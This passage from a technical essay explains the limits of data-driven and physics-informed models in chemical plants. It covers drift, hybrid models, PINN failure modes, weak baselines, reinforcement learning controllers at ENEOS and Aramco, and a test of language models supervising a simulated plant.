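With laboratory noise of 0.2 points, a temperature spread of 0.05 °C and 100 samples, the uncertainty in the estimated effect of temperature on purity is 0.2 ÷ (0.05 × 10), or 0.4 points per degree, which is nearly as large as the effect itself. A program that picks inputs by correlation might well drop temperature, even though purity depends heavily on it.

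If a test varies the temperature with a spread of 1 °C, the same 100 samples reduce the uncertainty to 0.02. Getting that precision from the ordinary records would take 400 times as many samples, or about 110 years' worth at one a day. Tight control of a variable therefore limits what anyone can learn about it from the records.

Tests can spoil product, which costs money. Box (1957) proposed a gentler approach called evolutionary operation, in which a plant makes small planned changes during normal production and repeats them until the effects stand out from the noise. He argued that this work had to be done on the plant itself, because moving a process from the laboratory to full scale can shift and distort the relation between its conditions and its yield. More laboratory work would therefore only find the best conditions for the laboratory.

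No plant will deliberately let a reactor approach its trip limit to see what happens, however, so tests cover mostly ordinary conditions.

### When the plant changes

Even a good test describes the plant only as it was at the time. Drift is a gradual change in the plant or its instruments that makes a once accurate model wrong. For example, deposits build up on heating surfaces, or a thermometer slowly loses its calibration. Kano and Fujiwara (2013) reviewed soft sensors in the process industries, drawing on a questionnaire survey. The practical problems they identified included changes in the process and its operating conditions, and differences between individual pieces of equipment. Because of these differences, a model fitted to one reactor may not suit another of the same design. Summer-school slides by the Funatsu Laboratory also list model degradation and maintenance among the problems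 of running a soft sensor.

Drift is hard to see in a single laboratory result. If results normally scatter around the estimates by 0.2 points, an error of 0.15 could be ordinary scatter. The average of 16 independent results scatters by only 0.2 ÷ √16, or 0.05 points, so a lasting error of 0.15 stands out. At one sample a day, though, collecting 16 takes more than two weeks.

Bias correction can hide drift in a model by keeping its estimates close to the laboratory results. The operator sees nothing unusual while the correction grows, so engineers need to watch the size of the correction as well as the remaining error. The argument for replacing operators' understanding with software depends on detecting drift in time, but laboratory tests may reveal it only after the plant has made a lot of product.

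A change in people's habits can look just like drift. Suppose a new crew in the steam example adds two units of steam per unit of impurity instead of three. The records now follow 95 − 0.5s, so the old formula is wrong even though nothing in the column or its instruments has changed.

Retraining deals with many of these problems but needs informative data. If engineers retrain on only the latest month, the model may lose what it had learned about winter or about an unusual feed. Data from a month of excellent control are particularly uninformative because the important variables will hardly have moved.

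### Where a learned model beats theory

In some problems a model with no mechanism does better than the available theory, and one of them matters directly to distillation: predicting how readily each component of a liquid escapes into the vapour. The pressure that a component contributes to the vapour is

pressure = share of the liquid × activity coefficient × vapour pressure of the pure component

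A component's activity coefficient is 1 in an ideal mixture. If it is 2, the component escapes twice as readily as from an ideal mixture. Except in simple cases, nobody can calculate these coefficients from first principles, so engineers often use a method called UNIFAC. They divide each molecule into chemical groups and calculate the mixture's behaviour from how the groups interact. Specialists have been refining the method since 1975.

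Jirasek, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning in Thermodynamics*, tried a method that used no chemistry. They made a table of activity coefficients for trace amounts of 240 solutes in each of 250 solvents at about 25 °C. Experimenters had measured only 4,094 of the 60,000 combinations. The team predicted the rest from those measurements, much as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings from other viewers' ratings.

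The model gives each solute and each solvent four numbers. To predict a mixture, it multiplies each of the solute's numbers by the matching number for the solvent and adds the results, which gives the natural logarithm of the activity coefficient. If the model used only two numbers for each, a solute with 1.2 and 0.3 in a solvent with 0.5 and −1.0 would give 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = 0.3, so the coefficient would be about 1.35. The program finds these numbers from the measured coefficients alone, without information about the size or structure of the molecules.

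To test the model, the team left out one measured mixture at a time, trained on the others and predicted the missing value. On the 3,342 mixtures to which UNIFAC could also be applied, the learned model predicted the logarithm of the coefficient to within 0.1, or roughly 10 per cent of the coefficient itself, in 50.0 per cent of cases, compared with 37.4 per cent for UNIFAC. The average error in the logarithm was 0.316 for the learned model and 0.635 for UNIFAC.

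UNIFAC may have had an advantage in the test, because its own parameters come from fits to experiments, possibly on some of the same mixtures. It can also make predictions for a new molecule if it has parameters for the molecule's groups, whereas the learned model has no parameters for a substance until somebody has measured it in at least one mixture. The study included only substances measured in at least two. Chemists also don't choose at random which mixtures to measure, so the unmeasured ones may be harder to predict.

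These records suit the question much better than the steam records did. Each one gives the measured result of putting a particular solute into a particular solvent, and an engineer wants to know the result for another pair. No operator was compensating for a hidden impurity, and an activity coefficient at a fixed temperature does not drift. Theory and machine learning can also be combined, and *Modified UNIFAC 2.0* (2024) describes a version of the physical method completed by machine learning.

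### Opacity and missing evidence

The four numbers for benzene give good predictions even though nobody can say what they mean, while the formula 95 − s/6 is easy to read but a terrible basis for decisions about steam. This contrast fits a general argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She holds that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a model is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity.

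Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only two types of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own type, and after enough moves the board is segregated. A person can learn from the model without following each coin or knowing how a programmer wrote the simulation. But the model showed only how segregation could arise. To explain segregation in a real city, researchers needed evidence that people's preferences about neighbours affected where they moved, which came many years later.

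Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin, and medicine already has extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, learned to predict diseases from the records of about 700,000 patients, but did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its designers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, a test in a patient's record revealed little. Sullivan takes this to suggest that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. The last network guessed people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its designers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it relied partly on grooming and on how people pose. Since people gain very different amounts of understanding from the three networks,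 Sullivan concludes that the difference comes from how much evidence there is for links like the one between moles and cancer.

Deep Patient's problem with diabetes is similar to the problem with the steam records, because both sets of data describe people's reactions as well as what they were reacting to.

The comparison shows that evidence matters, but opacity may still do harm. To gather evidence for a model's link to the plant, an engineer first has to know what the model relies on. In a one-line formula, the engineer can see the minus sign in front of steam. With a neural network, someone has to think of varying the steam input and watching the estimate, and has to repeat this at many operating points because the sign of the effect may differ between them. Sullivan accepts that people need some general knowledge of how a model works, and that indirect tests can supply it. But when those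 tests are harder to do, a false link is likely to go unnoticed for longer.

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) objects to the diagnosis that the link is missing, arguing that machine learning models are already grounded in measurements of the phenomenon. In Jensen's view, people instead lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the patterns that the model has found, a gap Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty.

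The steam formula fits this description well. Its link to the plant's records is very strong, but the records don't include the reason that steam and purity move together. An engineer who knows the reason can predict that the formula will fail as soon as steam changes for any other reason, such as a rise in its price. The coin-toss test would also have exposed the wrong sign, but would not have revealed that the operators were responding to an impurity.

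## Physical laws built into learned models

Even when nobody can explain how a catalyst or a living culture works, engineers know some things about the vessel around it. Material that flows in must flow out, react or stay inside, and heat from a reaction must either leave the vessel or stay in it. A model fitted only to plant records has to learn these facts from the data and may get them wrong. Engineers can instead build them in by fixing part of the model's equations in advance, or by adding a penalty during training for predictions that break a physical law.

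Conservation laws hold even in conditions that the records do not cover, so both methods should strengthen the first premise of the replacement argument, that the software gives correct outputs in the conditions the plant will operate in. How much the methods help depends on which laws the engineers include and whether the training works.

### A learned term inside a balance

In a hybrid model, physical laws fix part of the structure and data supply the rest. Take a well-stirred tank in which a dissolved chemical reacts while liquid flows in and out at the same rate. The concentration C of the chemical follows

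dC/dt = (F/V) × (C_in − C) − r(C, T)

where dC/dt is how fast C changes, F is the flow, V is the volume of liquid, C_in is the concentration in the feed, and r is the reaction rate, which depends on C and on the temperature T. The flow term comes from conservation of mass. The reaction rate may have no good theory behind it, so a program learns it from data, often with a neural network.

No instrument measures r directly. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 litres, the flow is 100 litres a minute, the feed contains 2.0 mol per litre and the tank contains 1.2 mol per litre. The flow alone would raise the concentration in the tank by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 mol per litre each minute. If the concentration actually rises by 0.03, the reaction must be using up 0.05, which is r. In training, the program puts the network's estimate of r into the equation, compares the resulting concentrations with the measured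 ones, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

The method goes back to Psichogios and Ungar's *A hybrid neural network‐first principles approach to process modeling* (1992). They modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank in which microbes grow while a pump gradually adds nutrient. Material balances formed the fixed part of the model, and a neural network estimated quantities that are hard to derive from theory, such as the growth rate. The hybrid predicted much more accurately than an ordinary neural network, within and beyond the range of the training data, and needed significantly fewer training examples.

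Agharafeie, Ramos and colleagues (2023) point out in their review, *From Shallow to Deep Bioprocess Hybrid Modeling*, that the test used simulated data. The test also compared the hybrid with two conventional ways of estimating unmeasured quantities, extended Kalman filtering (which keeps correcting a model's estimates as measurements arrive) and nonlinear optimisation. Both did better than the hybrid when a detailed mechanistic model was available, but the hybrid did better when that model was incomplete or unreliable. A learned term is therefore a substitute for missing theory, and engineers who have a good theory do better to use that theory.

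Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, show why building physical laws into a learned model reduces the data it needs. To learn how three inputs jointly affect a process, an engineer might try each at a high and a low setting, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 experiments. If theory supplies the effect of one input, four experiments are enough for the other two. The model can also predict the effect of the input covered by theory at values nobody has tried, but it gains no such ability for the other two.

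*Partial observations and conservation laws* (2019), a simulation study of a light-controlled bioreactor, found a similar benefit when it compared networks with and without fixed material balances. The networks with balances had lower errors at every amount of training data except the smallest, where no model was very accurate.

### A penalty for breaking the law

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, takes a time and a position as inputs and calculates a quantity such as concentration there. The law enters through the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

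loss = data error + w × equation error

To compute the equation error, the program picks many points in time and space, works out how fast the network's output changes there, and puts those rates of change into the governing equation. It then squares the difference between the equation's two sides and adds it to the total. The program needs no measurements at those points. According to *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022), Dissanayake and Phan-Thien pioneered the approach, and Raissi and colleagues later gave it its present name.

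Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, call such a penalty a soft constraint, because even a large training set does not guarantee that the network will obey the law. A small example shows why. A distillation column running steadily receives 10.0 kg/s of feed, so its products must also add up to 10.0, but the meters on the product pipes add up to 10.4. If q is the model's estimate of the total, then

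loss = (q − 10.4)² + w × (q − 10.0)²

With w set to 1, the loss is lowest at q = 10.2. Raising w to 9 moves the minimum to 10.04, and raising it to 99 moves it to 10.004. No finite weight gives exactly 10.0, because very close to that value, another small step towards it hardly reduces the equation error but still increases the data error.

A hard constraint makes the violation impossible. For instance, the network could predict only the share of the feed that leaves at the top, and the software could calculate the bottom flow as the remainder. The two flows would then add up to 10.0 whatever share the network predicted. The flow term in the stirred-tank equation is also a hard constraint, since training can change r but not the rest of the equation.

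Hard constraints lead to larger errors than soft ones when the built-in knowledge is wrong. If the true feed is 10.4 kg/s and the feed meter reads low, the hard version stays 0.4 too low however much data it receives, while the soft version with w = 1 is off by 0.2. Schweidtmann and colleagues warn that an error in the built-in knowledge biases the whole model. They advise engineers to start with only the knowledge they are certain of, then add more and check each time whether the predictions get better or worse.

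A correct constraint can also do little for accuracy. *A Simultaneous Approach for Training Neural Differential-Algebraic Systems of Equations* (2025) describes a hybrid bioreactor model that adjusts its network's output when necessary to keep quantities such as concentrations above a lower limit. This prevents the model from predicting negative concentrations, but the positive values it predicts can still be wrong. Its developers trained it on only two runs and did not expect it to generalise well.

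Soft constraints can keep a model's predictions very close to a physical law. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (2026) reports a test on a column whose operating conditions were changing. One of the laws in the loss was vapour-liquid equilibrium, which relates the composition of the vapour on a tray to that of the liquid. The PINN's average violation of this law was 0.000018, about 190 times smaller than the 0.0034 of the best purely data-driven model. Its typical prediction error was also 44.6 per cent lower. All five competitors were data-driven, so the result does not show whether the PINN would beat a hybrid model or a conventional tray-by-tray simulation.

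### Twenty degrees beyond the data

Reaction rates show how a model can obey conservation laws and still be dangerously wrong. For many reactions the rate follows the Arrhenius formula:

rate = A × exp(−E ÷ (R × T))

Here A is a constant for the reaction at a given composition, R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/(mol K), and T is the temperature in kelvin. The activation energy, E, determines how steeply the rate rises with temperature.

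Suppose E is 80 kJ/mol, and the plant has records only at 340 K and 350 K, or about 67 °C and 77 °C. If the rate at 340 K is set to 1.0, the formula gives about 2.2 at 350 K and 9.9 at 370 K. A straight line through the two recorded points gives 4.7 at 370 K, less than half the true rate.

The heat released is proportional to the rate, so the line also forecasts less than half the heat. If the reaction gives off 100 kW at 340 K, it gives off about 990 kW at 370 K, while the model forecasts about 470 kW. An optimiser using that forecast might rate a 600 kW cooling system as more than adequate. In the real reactor, the temperature would keep climbing as the reaction sped up and released still more heat, a process engineers call a runaway.

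A hybrid model that uses the straight line as its learned rate conserves mass, because every mole of reactant it uses up reappears as product. This is true at a rate of 4.7, just as it would be at 9.9. An energy balance would also add up, because it would correctly convert the wrong rate into heat. A validator that checked only for missing mass or energy would accept the forecast. A neural network in place of the line would have the same problem. Its curve might bend upwards or level off above 350 K, and the data give no basis for choosing between the two.

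Each further law excludes some errors and lets others through:

| Knowledge built in | What it secures | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mass balance | Product formed matches reactant used | The rate: 4.7 passes as easily as 9.9 |
| Energy balance | Temperature follows from heat released and heat removed | The heat released, if the rate is wrong |
| The rate rises with temperature | No reversed sign of the kind that confounding can produce | The steepness: 4.7 is above 2.2, so it passes |
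| Arrhenius formula | The right curve, if the measurements are exact | The activation energy, or a second reaction |

The Arrhenius formula helps most with extrapolation, but it also magnifies measurement errors. If the laboratory measures the rate at 350 K as 2.0, about 11 per cent too low, the fitted activation energy drops to 69 kJ/mol and the forecast at 370 K to 7.1, which is 28 per cent too low. If a second reaction sets in at 360 K, even exact measurements at the two lower temperatures would not reveal it. The predictions of any built-in mechanism get worse once something else governs the process.

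An imperfect law can still be useful where there are no data. Thompson and Kramer (1994), in *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, combined a simple model of penicillin fermentation with a neural network that corrected its errors. Where training data were missing, the extrapolation followed the simple model. In the reaction example, an Arrhenius formula with an activation energy of 70 kJ/mol would give about 7.4 at 370 K, which is still too low but much closer than 4.7.

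The software can also check whether it is extrapolating. Agharafeie and colleagues describe an early hybrid model, built by Schubert and colleagues for a real baker's yeast process, that used an expert system to decide under which conditions the network's predictions were reliable. In the reaction example, a rule that flagged every forecast above 350 K would catch the error even if nobody knew the true rate. This helps the second premise, that someone or something detects a wrong output in time. But the rule has to cover the input that matters. If impurities have poisoned the catalyst, a rule that checks only temperature won't flag a forecast at 345 K.

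### When training fails

A law in the loss has no effect on the plant's forecasts unless training finds a solution that obeys it. Krishnapriyan and colleagues tested PINNs on equations whose exact solutions are known. One of them describes a pattern that a current carries along at a constant speed, β:

∂u/∂t + β × ∂u/∂x = 0

The first term is how fast u changes over time at a fixed place, and ∂u/∂x is how steeply it changes from place to place. The pattern started as a sine wave, so the correct answer was the same wave, shifted. The PINN reproduced this at low speeds, but at speeds above 10 its error reached almost 100 per cent, even after extensive tuning. On another equation, which combines a reaction with diffusion, the error was 93 per cent at one setting.

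If u is the same everywhere and never changes, both terms of the equation are zero and it holds exactly. A network could therefore match the wave at the start, flatten it soon afterwards, and have a low equation error for nearly all of the remaining time.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that a larger weight on the equation error made the loss harder to minimise, while a smaller weight led to solutions that violated the physical law. Yet the network could represent the right answer. When they trained it first on the equation with a low speed and then raised the speed in steps, the error at a speed of 30 fell from 90 per cent to 2 per cent. For the reaction with diffusion, predicting one short stretch of time after another cut the error from 93 per cent to about 2 per cent.

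*FP64 is All You Need* (2025) argues that training stops too early on the way to the right solution, rather than getting trapped in a wrong one. Its remedy is to calculate with more digits, using 64-bit numbers. If that is correct, many of these failures may be easy to fix. In the failures it describes, however, the equation error is already close to zero while the solution is still far from the truth. An engineer therefore cannot accept a PINN based on a low equation error alone, and somebody has to compare it with measurements or with a solution from another method.

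### Weak baselines

Many papers recommend learned models for their speed. A conventional solver divides space and time into a grid and calculates step by step, which can take hours for a complicated flow. A trained network may give an answer almost at once. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined how fairly researchers had compared learned models with conventional solvers on equations of fluid flow and related problems.

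They applied two rules. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional method must be an efficient one for the problem. Suppose a network takes one second and has an error of 1 per cent, while a solver takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.001 per cent. The network is 100 times faster at these settings, but on a coarser grid the solver might reach an error of 1 per cent in half a second, which is half the network's time.

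McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles, of which 76 claimed that machine learning beat a standard method. Of those 76, 60 (79 per cent) used a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, which was at least 100 times faster than the original baseline in nine cases and outperformed the machine learning method in seven. Only four of the 82 articles reported that machine learning did worse, which is one reason the two researchers suspect that negative results often go unpublished.

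McGreivy and Hakim excluded PINNs from the count behind the 79 per cent figure because researchers already knew that standard methods outperform them when all the terms of an equation are known. They describe the standard methods as orders of magnitude faster. They report that PINNs have had some success at inferring unknown quantities from data, though apparently no more than the alternatives. Their review covers fluid mechanics, so the percentage may be different for chemical plants.

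Their rules still help in judging newer claims about reactors. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) reports a PINN that ran 5.34 times faster than a conventional solver, with an average error below 1 per cent. The benefit to an engineer depends on how fast the conventional solver would run if it were allowed a similar error.

Whether the network saves time also depends on how long it takes to train. If the solver needed 53.4 seconds per run and the network 10, each run would save 43.4 seconds, and it would take about 830 runs to make up for ten hours of training. An engineer with one design to check would lose time, but someone using the network as a fast simulator to train a controller might need many thousands of runs and could save a great deal of time.

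### Comparisons on bioreactors

When part of the theory is missing, accuracy on new conditions matters more than speed. Tipireddy, Perdikaris and colleagues (2019), in *A comparative study of physics-informed neural network models for learning unknown dynamics*, returned to the bioreactor of Psichogios and Ungar. In their simulations the true growth rate was

growth rate = 5S ÷ (10 + S + 10S²)

where S is the concentration of nutrient. Growth is fastest at S = 1, where the rate is about 0.24, and drops to about 0.15 at S = 3, because too much nutrient inhibits the cells. The networks had to recover this from simulated measurements of the cells, the nutrient and the volume.

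In one set of tests, the researchers trained the networks on a run that was half as long as the test run and had different starting concentrations. A PINN that had to learn the whole process failed, because its forecast followed the training run instead of the test run. When the network learned only the growth rate and the researchers put that rate into the known balances, the forecast agreed very well with the test run. The unfavourable result is more credible because Perdikaris had helped to develop PINNs.

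Another method, which trained the network through a step-by-step calculation in time, learned the whole process fairly well without the balances, but it was more accurate when it only had to learn the growth rate. The simulated data contained no noise, and Tipireddy and colleagues left noisy data to later work.

*A Physics-Informed Neural Network (PINN) framework for generic bioreactor modelling* (2025) compared PINNs, hybrid models and ordinary neural networks. The PINNs extrapolated better than the ordinary networks, particularly when data were sparse, and were about as accurate as the hybrids. This fits the earlier results, in which knowledge of the balances mattered more than how it was included. The comparison is not a fully independent test, since the same paper presents the PINN framework.

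Ordinary neural networks are a rather weak baseline for either method, because they have to learn from data what chemical engineers already know. A stronger baseline would be a mechanistic model with the same balances and a simple fitted formula for the unknown rate. For the reaction at 370 K, that formula is the Arrhenius equation, which has only two parameters to fit.

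## Learned controllers and language models that act on a plant

A wrong forecast harms a plant only when someone or something acts on it. With the models described so far, the forecast usually goes to an operator or to a predictive controller, which calculates each move from weights and limits an engineer can look up. Some newer software chooses the action more directly. Reinforcement learning can produce a controller that sets valve positions directly from measurements, and a language model can select a response based on a summary of the plant's condition. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used reinforcement learning on a working distillation column since 2022. Alhazmi's test of language models used only a simulated plant.

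### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to run a process by trying actions and recording their costs. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) explain the parts of this method for process engineers in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*. The state is the current condition of the process, such as its temperature and concentration. An action is a change the controller can make, such as increasing the flow of coolant. After each action, the process moves to a new state and the program receives a cost, or a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. Over many trials, the program learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy has the lowest total cost over time, so it may incur a cost now to avoid a larger one later.

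In one of their examples, strong cooling lowers the temperature 90 per cent of the time, and a disturbance cancels the effect in the other 10 per cent. Some made-up costs show what a program would learn from this. Suppose a reactor is too hot, every minute above the target costs 10, and strong cooling costs another 2. Ordinary cooling costs nothing extra but brings the temperature back within a minute only half the time. If V is the expected total cost until the reactor is back on target, then

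strong cooling: V = 12 + 0.1 × V, so V is about 13.3

ordinary cooling: V = 10 + 0.5 × V, so V = 20

Strong cooling is therefore better. The program doesn't know the percentages, so it has to learn this by trial. One family of methods keeps an estimate of the total cost for each action in each state and corrects it after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (cost of this step + estimated cost from the new state − old estimate)

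Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a single attempt counts. If the estimate for strong cooling is 20, a is 0.5 and the attempt succeeds, the new estimate is 20 + 0.5 × (12 + 0 − 20) = 16. If a is gradually reduced over many attempts, the estimate settles near 13.3. A distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, too many for a table of estimates, so a neural network or another fitted function usually replaces the table.

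Engineers put their knowledge into the program through the costs they set. If an engineer sets the extra cost of strong cooling at 12 instead of 2, the total cost of strong cooling rises to about 24.4. The program then learns to use ordinary cooling, which leaves the reactor too hot for two minutes on average instead of 1.1. The mistake cannot be detected from training, because the program has correctly minimised the cost it was given. Takamitsu Matsubara is a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which helped to develop the algorithm that ENEOS uses. He calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. In a statement published by Yokogawa (2023), the Japanese automation company that supplies the software, he recommends building knowledge of process control into the reward.

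Engineers' knowledge also enters through the simulator. The program needs many attempts, including bad ones that would be unacceptable in a real plant, so engineers usually train it on a simulated plant. The program therefore learns from the simulation how often strong cooling works. If deposits in the real cooler have made strong cooling no better than ordinary cooling, the program will keep using extra coolant with no benefit. A simulator that contains the straight-line reaction rate from the earlier example would be worse, because a program could learn from it that a hot reactor is easy to cool.

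Engineers can vary the simulator's quantities during training so that the policy copes with a range of values. This covers uncertainty within the chosen model. Bloor and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure, such as whether it omits a second reaction.

They also point out that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee stability. Common methods for handling limits try to satisfy them on average, which is usually not enough in engineering. If a reactor trips at 3,000 kPa and its pressure peaks at 2,700 in one run and 3,100 in the next, the average peak of 2,900 is within the limit, but the reactor still tripped in the second run. Engineers who want firm limits have to enforce them outside the learned policy.

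### Two valves at Yokkaichi

At its plant in Yokkaichi, ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from a mixture of hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The business belonged to JSR Corporation until April 2022. Staff had tried to automate one column with both basic control loops and more advanced control, but neither worked, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Swings in the column's liquid level could spoil the product, and staff wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or snow could also disturb the process by suddenly changing the air temperature.

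Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk about the project by Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager. Sakura said the team looked for a task that still kept operators busy, had a clear aim and produced useful data, and that it did not want to replace conventional controllers where they already worked well.

The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and operating data, then trained the learning program on it. They compared the controller's behaviour with past records and live data. According to Yokogawa (2022), they checked whether its control was stable, what it did when problems occurred and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or saw no clear energy saving, they trained it further.

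For the next six months the software only recommended settings, and operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After that, the controller moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks, and operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional operation.

The controller ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time. Sakura said that nobody had to take over and that the column made no off-specification product. The operators were nervous, though. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the test to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it could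 move the valves in ways they had not thought of. They knew the column well enough to run it by hand, but they could not tell whether an unfamiliar move was a mistake. A colleague said that the staff could learn new techniques by watching the controller.

Over the following year the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, and the companies report that the column used about 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Sakura has more recently reported that the controller has been in routine use for over four years without problems caused by the model.

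All of these figures come from the user and the vendor, and Control Global produced its article with Yokogawa's support. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the 40 per cent saving applies only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was half of a column's steam, for example, the total saving would be 20 per cent. The comparison is with an earlier period, so differences in weather, feed or equipment may explain some of the saving.

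The companies' accounts of drift are also hard to reconcile. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The account with the staff interviews says that a new version, which Yokogawa had improved using data from the first run, started in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. These may be different shutdowns. If they are the same one, the case shows that engineers can successfully update a learned controller, which is a less impressive result than showing that the controller needs no update.

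Even with these reservations, four years of production is good evidence for the first premise of the replacement argument, that the software's outputs are correct. But the task is narrow. The controller moves two valves to keep a level within 5 per cent of its target, and the company chose the task because it suited the method. The operators who could take over in 2022 had also been doing the job by hand until shortly before then.

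### Fadhili and the plants that only take advice

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated controllers of the same kind were running a much larger operation, the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive the gases off. It reuses the solution, so a change in one part of the unit affects the others.

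The project proceeded much like the one at Yokkaichi. Engineers trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, one part of the unit at a time. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that they also used the simulator to test how the controllers handled disturbances and behaved near their limits. The existing control system kept its safety functions. Yokogawa reports that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by about 5 per cent, with far fewer manual interventions. It describes these results as initial and says a detailed evaluation is still under way. Its announcement does not give the period or the baseline for these figures.

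The controllers learned on a simulator, which is a model that engineers had to build, although Engineer Live writes that the method finds control strategies "without predefined models". Engineer Live also writes that the method can adapt to situations outside its training. Yokogawa, in its own definition, claims only that such a controller can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

Other companies still leave the decision to people. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes hybrid models that the German company Evonik uses at Marl and Antwerp. The models draw on more than a million simulations run in advance and recommend operating conditions within seconds, but operators review the advice before acting on it. After Evonik introduced a dashboard based on the models at one distillation process in late 2024, daily steam use fell by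 an average of 6 per cent. Automatic transfer of the recommendations to the control system is still in development. Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a pilot for a plant in Singapore that likewise only advises operators and engineers. Both projects are at the advisory stage that the Yokkaichi operators went through for six months.

### A language model for abnormal situations

The Yokkaichi controller took over a routine task. Alhazmi, of the Saudi chemical company SABIC, tested whether general-purpose language models could handle situations in which routine control fails. Each model supervised the basic control loops of the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, with no training on the plant.

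The test had 13 scenarios. In five, the basic loops could cope with a disturbance and the right response was to leave them alone. In another five, the disturbance would trip the plant unless something intervened. The remaining three were changes in product grade that the basic loops could not follow. Each scenario was run with three noise patterns, giving the 39 runs mentioned earlier, and each run lasted up to 48 simulated hours.

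An alarm or a regular check every two hours triggered the model, at most 12 times per run. Software first turned the raw measurements into a summary that included how far the plant was from each limit and how soon it would get there on its present course. The model could ask a simulator what a proposed action would do. It then chose one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It could change a setpoint within limits, switch on one of two protective components, start a prepared procedure such as cutting production by a quarter, do nothing, or order a shutdown, which counted as a failure. It could not move a valve directly. Before any action reached the plant, a validator checked its size and timing and, for setpoint changes and protective components, simulated the next six hours.

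In one run, the mixture of reactants drifted and the reactor-pressure alarm sounded after 2.9 hours. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 identified the problem, switched on extra control loops that correct the mixture, then cut production and adjusted the reactor level. The pressure stayed below its limit for the full 48 hours. With the basic control loops alone, the plant tripped at about six hours.

| Supervisor | Runs within limits (of 39) | Runs with a correct diagnosis (of 39) | Cost per run |
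|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic loops only | 24 | – | – |
| Engineered control logic | 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 33 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 32 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 30 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 29 | $0.07 |

Sonnet-5 at high effort named the cause in all 15 dangerous runs. The cheapest model kept the plant within limits just as often, at about one-thirtieth of the cost. Alhazmi concludes that the result depends on the surrounding system (the summary, the restricted actions and the instructions) and that the model is replaceable.

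One of the grade changes shows how much the summary matters. It gave the target grade and the measured grade side by side, and Sonnet-5 did nothing, leaving the product 13.6 percentage points from its target. When the software also calculated the difference between the two, which someone had to know was worth reporting, the model corrected the grade to within 0.2 points.

### What made the dangerous runs easier

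The rule table described earlier had the same summary, actions and validator as the language models. It used rules from general practice, such as cutting production when pressure is critical and switching on the protective components when an alarm persists. Yet in the dangerous runs it kept the plant as safe as the best language models did.

This was possible because the remedy was already installed. Alhazmi had created the basic version of the plant by switching off two components of a control strategy published in 1996, and switching them back on was enough to prevent the trips. The study therefore shows that a language model can choose well from remedies that engineers have prepared, but no scenario required a new one.

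The clearest difference was in diagnosis, but the rule table, which got two of 15 right, is a weak baseline because it did not try to work out causes. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as correct if any of the model's diagnoses was right, although an operator following the advice as it came would also have seen any wrong ones. The final diagnosis was right less often.

The 15 runs were also variations on a few disturbances. Twelve involved the same imbalance between reactants, either alone, combined with another disturbance, in a milder form or at higher production. The other three involved a loss of feed. Alhazmi did not add artificial sensor or valve faults, although the study lists them among abnormal situations. Even if all 39 runs had been independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence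 level.

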